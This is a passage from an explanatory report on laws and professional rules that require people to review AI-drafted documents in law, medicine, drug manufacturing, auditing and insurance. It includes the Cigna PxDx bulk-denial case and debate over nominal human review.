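In 1989 the Supreme Court called the signer's duty "personal, nondelegable" and held that judges could use the rule to punish only the signer, not the firm. Since 1993 the firm normally shares responsibility, and an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Judges can begin the process themselves without that delay, but the federal appeals court that covers New York generally requires them to find bad faith when they do. A lawyer who didn't read a brief may not have acted in bad faith, and so could escape a penalty.

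The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model ethics rules that most states have adapted. Its Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion from July 2024, applies them to AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers should check the citations and analysis in anything they file. But a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if they have checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate.

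That advice is practical, but a small test doesn't justify much confidence. If a lawyer checks 50 contracts and finds no mistakes, the tool could still be getting about 6% of contracts wrong, or 60 in a set of 1,000.

Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes giving an AI the facts for a pleading can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the AI saved. The bill may be one of the few routine records of how long the lawyer spent on the review.

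Some judges wanted more than a signature. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they would not file AI-drafted text or that it would be checked "using print reporters or traditional legal databases, by a human being". But lawyers had to file the certificate when they first appeared in a case, often before they had drafted anything, so they were promising to review the text rather than confirming that they had.

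Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers who had used AI to disclose this in the filing and certify that each citation "has been verified as accurate". The certificate accompanies the finished document but doesn't specify who did the verifying. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate for all its cases in 2023 and dropped the idea in 2024. Lawyers had objected that existing rules already covered the problem. Those rules do oblige lawyers to check their filings, but they don't require a record of the check.

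### Witnesses in New South Wales and England

Courts in New South Wales, Australia, treat a witness's evidence differently from a lawyer's argument. The Supreme Court's practice note, reproduced in the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), has applied since February 2025 and bans using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references. It also bans using AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence, and each affidavit or statement must say that nobody did this.

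The ban applies even if the witness reviews the draft. Suppose a witness says a car "seemed to be going quite fast", and an AI turns this into "the car was speeding". The witness might read the sentence carefully, agree with it and sign. But the court wouldn't see the hesitation in the original words, which the other side's lawyer might have wanted to ask about.

The limits of the ban are not entirely clear. The note doesn't apply to software that only corrects grammar or spelling, or that transcribes or translates. But a program that makes a rambling answer grammatical may also change its emphasis, and the witness may not notice. Lawyers can also use AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting an affidavit. If an AI summary of the documents shapes a lawyer's questions to a witness, it could influence the evidence even though AI wrote none of it.

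AI is allowed in written arguments, but the author must verify in the text itself that every citation and reference to the evidence exists, is accurate and is relevant. The author can't rely solely on generative AI for this check. A lawyer who looked up the cases but didn't consider whether they were relevant would break this rule, which makes it more specific than Rule 11. It still doesn't require a list of who opened which case.

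An expert witness needs the court's permission to use generative AI to draft any part of a report. If the court agrees, the expert must identify the AI-assisted parts and the program, and normally attach a record of how they used it, such as the prompts, so that another expert could repeat the work. This record does not show how the expert checked the text.

Lawyers who break the ban on AI-written evidence risk contempt of court and could have the material thrown out, according to Neilson's *'Not a substitute'* (2024). Since January 2026, the same practice note has applied in the lower courts that hear smaller cases, under the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026). The legal publisher By Lawyers reports that the state's court rules now also cover AI in affidavits.

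England and Wales have no equivalent yet. A witness there signs a *statement of truth* and can face contempt proceedings for a false statement made "without an honest belief in its truth". A witness who skimmed an AI draft and honestly thought it was right would probably not be in contempt. Lawyers answer to their professional regulators and the court. Responsibility also extends beyond the person who signs, since the High Court said in *Ayinde* that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers comply.

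The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended new rules in October 2026. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts would have to disclose such use in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. The Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), had already stated that transcription and spell-checking would not need a declaration.

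The council would not require lawyers to declare that they had used AI for their own arguments. It also rejected a general duty to name the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Under these proposals, a lawyer in London could file an AI-drafted argument under their own name with no further statement, while one in Sydney would have to verify the citations in the text. The English approach relies more on opponents, who can check a cited case but not a witness's memory.

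These were still recommendations in late 2026, and the committee that writes the civil court rules would have to turn them into a practice direction. It may well do so, since the working group's chair, Sir Colin Birss, was about to become England's most senior civil judge. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge has already told experts to be open about their use of AI, in line with the council's report.

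### Clinical notes

Medicare's signature rules make a doctor who uses a scribe responsible for authenticating the note but don't specify how to review it. Guidance for AI scribes is more explicit about the risk. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government body, warns of automation bias in its 2025 guidance and tells clinicians to check the scribe's output before relying on it. Ahpra, which regulates Australian health practitioners, also expects them to check that AI-drafted records are accurate and relevant.

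Neither body requires a separate record of that check. A clinician who ignores the advice hasn't broken a law on scribes, but a regulator could consider that when deciding whether they had met professional standards. The question is only likely to arise after a patient complains or comes to harm.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance is for organisations rather than individual signers. Under the guidance, hospitals should have a governance structure for AI, train staff, monitor the tools once they are in use, and report safety problems. It was voluntary when it appeared, so a hospital could not lose accreditation for ignoring it.

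A hospital following this advice might notice that its AI scribe often omits allergies, a pattern no single doctor would see enough notes to establish. But the hospital could monitor its software well while its doctors signed notes without reading them. Monitoring the software and reviewing each note catch different problems, so guidance on one is a poor substitute for guidance on the other.

Texas is one of the states that require review by law. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations. As a condition, they must review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Civil penalties under the act range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, and the highest are for people who deliberately misuse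 health information for financial gain.

This is a duty to review, so a Texas doctor could break it by signing an accurate record without reading it. It is less certain which records the duty covers, because the condition applies to "all records" but appears in a provision about diagnosis. If a scribe only writes down what a doctor dictated, the doctor could argue that the provision doesn't apply because nobody used AI for diagnosis. That argument would be weaker if the scribe also suggested an assessment and plan. The act sets no minimum reading time and doesn't require the doctor to document what they compared.

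Illinois combined both approaches in a 2025 law on psychotherapy. A licensed therapist can use AI to prepare notes but keeps full responsibility for its output. If the software records or transcribes the session, the therapist needs the client's written consent. For treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations, the therapist must also review and approve what the AI produced. Violators can be fined up to $10,000. The stricter rule for plans is understandable, because a wrong plan can affect the client even if nobody consults the notes.

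### Drug manufacturing

US drug rules require one person to prepare, date and sign the master production record, and a second person to independently check, date and sign it. They also require the batch-record checks described earlier and an investigation of any unexplained discrepancy.

These rules assume that a person wrote the master record. If an AI wrote it, the first signer may be reviewing it for the first time, just like the second signer. Neither could then explain from memory why, for example, a mixing step takes 20 minutes. The second signature would still add a check, but the company would lose the knowledge that the first signer used to gain by preparing the record.

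Skipping a required review makes the drug legally adulterated, and the FDA can act against the company and the people responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court confirmed that an executive with the power to prevent or correct a violation can be guilty of a misdemeanor even without knowing about it. In the Purolea case, the FDA applied existing duties, not a new rule on AI, to documents that AI agents had written.

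European regulators are drafting a rule on AI. *Annex 22*, from the network of medicines inspectorates PIC/S, would add to the European Union's guidelines on *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), the standards for making medicines. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An AI-written master production record would probably count as critical, because every batch depends on it. In its letter to Purolea, by contrast, the FDA allowed AI-drafted documents if the right person reviewed them.

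For less critical uses, the draft would make qualified staff responsible for ensuring that a language model's output suits its purpose. It sets stricter requirements for other AI models that advise a human operator. If the company relies on the operator and tests the model less, it must define the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance". Depending on the risk, it may have to review every output under a written procedure.

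The draft would require a company to monitor how consistently the operator works, as it already does for manual inspection. This goes well beyond naming a reviewer, because an operator could have a certificate and a procedure, sign every form, and still miss most of the model's mistakes. Rule 11, the New South Wales note and the Texas law don't require anyone to measure how well the signer reviews.

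In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a problem that was missed when AI outputs were reviewed one at a time. A drug company used AI to classify *deviations*, which are departures from the planned process. Each classification looked plausible, and the quality team approved it. Bhandari's team had to compare several months of results to see that the model always rated one site's deviations as medium or low risk. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The site's reports lacked words such as "sterile", so the model rated its deviations too low.

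Suppose one deviation in ten at such a site is truly high risk. A reviewer who sees a single "medium" has no reason to be suspicious. But if the ratings were accurate, a run of 60 deviations with none rated high would occur less than once in 500 times. Someone has to be responsible for looking at all 60 together, and a rule that only requires approval of each item doesn't make anyone responsible for that.

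Under the draft, a model's acceptance criteria should also be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. To apply this, a company must know how well its staff performed before the AI, and many companies probably don't. If a company thought its inspectors caught "nearly all" defects but they actually caught 80%, it could either reject a model that would have caught more or keep pretending that its inspectors did better than 80%.

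Annex 22 may change a lot before anyone has to follow it. Regulators consulted on it from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments (European Medicines Agency [EMA], 2026). Many respondents seemed to support allowing generative AI, so EMA announced in *Good manufacturing practice* that it would hold a workshop in June and July 2026. It asked experts whether automated safeguards could reliably contain fabricated data, how much human oversight would still be needed, and whether some decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards.

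The agency's inspectors planned to send the European Commission a final text of Annex 22 in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). On November 4, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. The exclusion of language models, which EMA has openly reconsidered, remains a proposal until the Commission publishes a final version.

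### Audit files

Auditors already work under a kind of rule that most of law and medicine lack. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, requires an audit file that an experienced auditor from outside the engagement could understand. The file must show what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both. Senior staff must evaluate whether the team performed the work and whether the results support the conclusions.

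ISA 230, the international standard that the UK has adopted, requires the file to record the reviewer, the date and the "extent" of the review. The reviewer doesn't have to initial every page, but the file has to show which work they reviewed. If a partner looked only at the summary, a file recording that they reviewed everything would be wrong, even if every number in it was correct.

These duties don't depend on whether a person or an AI drafted a working paper. PCAOB staff reported in July 2024, after talking to audit firms about generative AI, that firms still held the people who used the tools responsible for the results. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance that added no new requirements but included a worked example of an AI tool and advice on documenting its use. An accompanying review found that the six largest firms did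 not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality, so they could show that they had approved a tool but not whether it made audits better or worse.

UK auditors also had a warning about automation bias before EU law included one. The explanatory material in ISA 220, the standard on managing audit quality, lists automation bias, overconfidence and groupthink among the biases that can impair an auditor's judgement. It suggests remedies such as involving more experienced people. The standard makes the lead partner responsible for supervision and review, and requires them to examine the documents on significant matters and judgements.

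Poor documentation can lead to a bad inspection result, and serious violations can lead to fines or a ban. But required records can be forged. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the audit firm BF Borgers of failing to follow auditing standards in audits that companies used in more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates, and the papers falsely showed that the lead partner and a second reviewer had approved the work. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC.

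The detailed rules didn't prevent this, but they made it easier to prove, because investigators could compare the files with earlier years' files and with what staff said they had done. In a profession that requires no record of review, investigators have only the signature and the signer's memory.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many sectors and sets its strictest duties for AI systems it classes as "high-risk". The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

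The main duty therefore falls on the provider, not the signer. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The act sets no fine for a reviewer who approves everything without looking, but a company that violates these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

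Being aware of a bias is much easier than resisting it. A provider might display a notice telling users not to rely too heavily on the output, and the reviewer could truthfully confirm having read it, but the experiments described earlier suggest that the notice would have little effect. Beyond warnings, Article 14 also requires suitable interface tools and oversight in proportion to the risk. However, nobody has to show what share of the system's errors a reviewer catches.

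Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the act mentions and that its legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the act divides responsibility badly. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but many of its causes lie with the organisation that uses the system. Even if the provider designs a clear screen, a manager can give the reviewer too many cases to read. They question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

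Article 14 does specify a procedure for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation can't act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration or asylum work from this requirement as disproportionate, though these are among the settings where a mistaken identification could do the most harm.

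The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit. For AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

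Even then, Article 14 won't cover many of the documents that professionals sign. The act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judge research the law, but not AI that helps write legal briefs, audit papers or drug batch records. An AI scribe could qualify as high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, but one that only transcribes and summarises may not. So although Article 14 is the only one of these rules that spans many sectors, it is less useful for judging sign-offs than the narrower rules for drug makers and auditors.

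### A correct document that nobody read

Someone who signs an AI draft without reading it, when the draft turns out to be correct, has broken a rule that requires review but not one that only makes the signer responsible for the result.

US courts disagree about whether Rule 11 lets judges sanction a lawyer for signing a sound complaint without investigating it first. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), lawyers had filed complaints copied from another lawyer's after little investigation of their own. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld sanctions, reasoning that a lawyer who files without adequate investigation breaks the rule even if the complaint turns out to be sound. Two years later, in *In re Keegan Management*, the appeals court for the western states held that judges can't punish a lawyer for a well-founded complaint merely because the lawyer failed to investigate first.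 A lawyer who signs a sound AI-written complaint unread might therefore face sanctions in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco.

| Document | Who must check it | Required record of the check | Does signing a correct draft unread break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court filing | The lawyer who signs | None beyond the signature | Courts disagree |
| Written argument in New South Wales, if drafted with AI | The author | A statement that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant | Yes |
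| English witness statement | The witness | A signed statement of truth | Probably not contempt, if the witness honestly believed it |
| Texas medical record, if AI helped with diagnosis | The practitioner | None in the AI provision | Yes |
| US drug batch record | A second person at significant steps, then the quality unit | Names and signatures, and the quality unit's approval | Yes |
| US audit working paper | More senior members of the audit team | Reviewer's name and date | Yes, if the reviewer signs without reviewing |
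| Output of a high-risk AI system in the EU, once the rules apply | People whom the organisation assigns | The system's logs | Not by itself |

Rules about results let an expert spend an hour on a risky document and a minute on a routine one, and they don't need rewriting whenever the software changes. They work reasonably well in court, where an opponent will look for errors, but less well where mistakes rarely come to light.

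In an invented example, one AI-drafted note in 100 contains a serious error, and a doctor who reads the notes catches a third of these errors. One in ten of the missed errors is later discovered and costs the doctor $10,000. Reading a note therefore saves the doctor about $3 on average, which hardly justifies ten minutes of work for someone who cares only about the penalty. If the software becomes ten times more accurate, the saving falls to about 30 cents. Most doctors also care about their patients, but the rule gives them very little additional reason to read the notes.

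Suppose a regulator instead checks one signed note in 100 and charges $10,000 for each one the doctor never read. Skipping the reading would then cost an average of $100 per note, however good the software is. If the drafts were nearly always right, some of the extra reading would waste time. The penalty also works only if the regulator can tell which notes the doctor read, and most of the records these rules require would not show that.

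## Can a duty of human review be met in name only?

Some rules allow an organization to do something only after a human review. An insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment once a doctor has considered the claim, and a clinic may leave an AI warning off a message once a clinician has read it. If the review is only nominal, errors get through and the patient also loses a protection that would otherwise have applied. Courts and regulators have rejected some nominal reviews they discovered, but few of these rules require anyone to prove that a review took place.

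### Bulk denials at Cigna

US health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor must review the claim first. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars.

Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the diagnoses that justified each procedure. Software compared incoming claims with the list and put those that didn't match into batches. A company doctor, or medical director, then signed the denials. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one recalled that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

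Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a *prior authorization*, a request for approval before treatment, according to a follow-up article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. At that rate, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, the equivalent of about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. Some medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

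Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for denying a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at it, could cost a few hundred dollars. For small claims, it was cheaper to pay. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Company officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let Cigna deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A real review would probably have cost more than that, so if Cigna couldn't have signed denials in bulk, it would probably have kept paying most of these claims rather than review them carefully.

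PxDx consists of a list and matching software, and the process didn't require modern AI. Many of the denials may have been correct. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's design, said it targeted care Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful. Nobody outside the company seems to know what share of the 300,000 patients should have been covered.

### Cigna's defense and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody was refused care.

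Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

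The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors signed the denials. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also rejected Cigna's similar argument about a California law that lets only qualified clinicians deny care on medical grounds. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

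Patients may not know how an insurer reached its decision, which makes these cases hard to bring. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their legal claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had denied their insurance claims some other way. A fourth left the case in August 2026 (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). Only one of the two remaining plaintiffs still has a claim under California law.

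Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 24. The parties asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29 to argue that the case should cover everyone affected. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. UnitedHealth faces a suit over nH Predict, an algorithm it allegedly used to deny care to older patients. That case has survived a major challenge, and the company has had to turn over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

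### Would newer insurance laws have stopped it?

When Cigna was using PxDx, California already required a clinician to make these decisions. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since 2025, adds that software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

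This would have made PxDx much harder to defend. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it would apply whether or not PxDx counts as an algorithm. Even by Cigna's own account, the doctors worked mainly from codes and a coverage policy, and Cigna doesn't mention the patient's history. The company could argue that history isn't "applicable" to a cheap blood test, but it would still have to explain how a doctor considered each patient's circumstances.

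The law is less useful for finding out what the doctor did. It sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the doctor to record which documents they opened. State officials can inspect the software and must check compliance during periodic visits, so they could ask for the insurer's logs.

According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), more than a dozen states now have laws on insurers' use of AI. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes the laws in Iowa, Utah and Washington, and Fox News describes Arizona's. Several of these laws apply only to prior authorization, so they would not have covered PxDx, which Cigna used after treatment.

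| State law | What it requires for a denial on medical grounds | Would it cover denials after treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A clinician considers the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and their circumstances | Yes |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A doctor conducts an "individual review" and uses "independent medical judgment" | Apparently, since it covers claims |
| Washington SB 5395 | A clinician reviews the same three things as in California | No |
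| Utah SB 319, from 2027 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgment | No |
| Iowa HF 2635 | A qualified reviewer decides, and AI is not the sole basis | No |

Small differences in a law's wording could also matter. Nebraska bars insurers from using AI output as the "sole basis" for a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer could argue that a doctor's signature supplies a second basis, however quickly the doctor signed. Texas avoids this problem by banning automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", according to the AMA, the main US doctors' association. But Texas allows these systems for administrative support, and an insurer might argue that sorting claims into batches is administrative.

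Iowa requires insurers to give the treating provider a written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications. This helps if the worry is that an unqualified person made the decision, but Cigna's medical directors were doctors, so the attestation would have been true whether or not they reviewed the claims. Washington's requirement to report the percentage of denials that AI aided seems more promising, because it could at least show officials where to look. An Oklahoma bill would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. The bill would come close to letting the push of a button count as legal review.

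Many patients fall outside state laws like these. Well over half of US workers with employer health coverage are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself, and federal law largely exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, has its own federal rules, which also require a clinician to review denials.

### Duties that lapse after a review

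Insurers may refuse to pay only after a human review. Other rules impose a duty on anyone using AI but waive it if a person has reviewed the output.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health to tell them that AI generated the message and how to contact a human. The clinic can leave out both the disclosure and the contact instructions if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't define those words or require a record of the review.

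A clinic gains only a little from a nominal review here, since the notice it avoids is short and costs little. It may still prefer to omit the notice, because people in a 2025 survey experiment by Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University were slightly less satisfied with a message if they were told that AI had written it. The patient could lose more. In Biro's simulation, one AI draft wrongly described a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. A notice might have prompted a worried parent to phone the clinic and check, which they have less reason to do if they think the doctor wrote the message.

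Most of the physicians in that simulation missed the error, and any who had read the draft would still have qualified for the exemption. So the exemption can remove a warning from a dangerous message even when everyone follows the rules. There is still a reasonable case for it, because patients would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every message, including those a doctor had carefully corrected.

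Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which applies from August 2026, has a similar exemption for publishers. Anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless the text has been through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

A publisher can satisfy the second condition by accepting responsibility, and readers can hold it to that. The first depends on what somebody did before publication, and the article doesn't specify what would prove it. A December 2025 draft of the EU's voluntary code on labelling would have had publishers record who was responsible, when that person approved the text and what review arrangements the publisher had. Such a record is better than nothing, but an editor who approved 200 articles in an hour could complete it truthfully.

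#### Data protection law

European data protection law is stricter about nominal reviewers. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could therefore try to escape this restriction by adding a person to the process.

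In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities warned that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. When it assesses the system's risks, the company should also record how much human involvement there is.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view in its guidance on AI. Reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, and their involvement can't be a "token gesture". If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat the decisions as solely automated. Routine agreement alone isn't enough to show that review was missing, because even a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with an accurate system.

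Parliament put the idea into law in 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated in the UK if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same act allowed companies to make more decisions automatically, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. A company that can lawfully let software decide has less reason to use a token reviewer.

Courts have applied the principle too. Uber told Dutch judges that its staff had reviewed signs of fraud before it deactivated several drivers' accounts. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this involvement was much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's top court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. The decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee approves whatever the score implies.

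In practice, unlike under AB 3030, the company has to produce the evidence, though only after someone complains. A person whose account is closed can ask who reviewed the decision and what they looked at, and the company may lose if it has no good answer.

#### Software that a clinician could check

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device, which spares its developer FDA review. One condition, set by Congress in 2016, is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations and that the developer doesn't intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations.

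This exemption depends on whether a clinician could check the software's reasoning. The developer keeps it even if no clinician ever does, so it doesn't need to fake a review. It supports its claim to the exemption with evidence about the product. In 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how its logic works and how well it performed in testing. The FDA also said that software for urgent decisions wouldn't qualify, because clinicians wouldn't have time to check it. A January 2026 revision relaxed some other parts of the guidance, for example by tolerating some software that offers only a single recommendation.

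Software can make human review possible even if the people using it rarely catch its mistakes, so asking whether a review is possible is sensible but not enough to justify relying on one. The dermatology physicians in Chanda's experiment had the AI's sources in front of them and still often judged that a passage supported a wrong answer.

### Who benefits from requiring a reviewer?

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks many requirements for human oversight do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green cites research suggesting that they mostly can't. People defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. An official can then defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the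 person supervising it, and the public gets less protection than the policy implies.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't want to remove people and leave the algorithm in charge.

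Elish is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators. In Elish's account, people who take the blame in this way protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

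The usual reply is that removing the human would be worse. If a named person has to approve a decision, regulators can question that person and patients can challenge them. California requires an insurer that denies a request to give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible.

Cigna's case gives some support to each side. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by a medical director, Cheryl Dopke. According to the internal records, Dopke denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. A name and a phone number don't help much at that volume. If doctors had phoned her about one in 20 of those denials, she would have had about 3,000 calls to return, or over 140 every working day.

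Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. The appeal eventually worked because an independent doctor outside Cigna read his medical record and decided, seven months after the test, that it was justified.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong, and 5% of those patients appealed and won, appeals would correct 1,500 denials and leave 28,500 wrong ones in place. The reversal rate on appeal is also a poor measure of how often an insurer is wrong. The widely repeated claim that UnitedHealth's algorithm has a 90% error rate comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those who did may well have had unusually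 strong cases.

Requiring a doctor's decision did help Cigna's patients in another way, because the plans' promise that a medical director would decide gave Judge Drozd a standard to hold the company to. If the plans had said that software would decide, the patients would have lost one of their best arguments. The doctors' names were useful too, because reporters used Cigna's spreadsheet of denials by doctor to show how many each one had signed.

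But Green's worry also applies here. One former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea, and the company used PxDx for more than a decade before the public heard about it. During that time, each denial looked like a doctor's medical judgment. The requirement helped patients only after employees talked and internal documents leaked.

Elish's idea fits Cigna less well. The press named three of the doctors, but the patients sued the company. Cigna had designed the list and sent the doctors monthly scorecards of how fast they cleared cases. If former employees are right, the doctors knew they weren't opening the files, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading equipment. A better example might be a clinician who has to approve dozens of AI-drafted messages between appointments. The clinic saves time and can leave off the AI notice, while the clinician may have to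 answer for an error they had little chance of catching.

Green wrote about governments, but his test would also suit an insurer. Before using PxDx, Cigna could have had doctors read the full files for a random 1,000 of the claims it would reject. If the doctors had approved only one, there would be a fair argument for letting the software deny such claims openly, with an easy appeal. If they had approved 200, the same process would wrongly deny about 60,000 of 300,000 claims, and a doctor's signature on each letter wouldn't make that acceptable.

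## Could AI do the checking instead?

AI could probably do some of the checks. In two trials of medical diagnosis, AI working alone scored at least as well as doctors using it, and an AI proofreader has come close to senior radiologists at finding planted mistakes. But AI checkers are poor at noticing what a document leaves out, and a second AI often makes the same mistakes as the first.

### AI alone against doctors with AI

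In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use the AI model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

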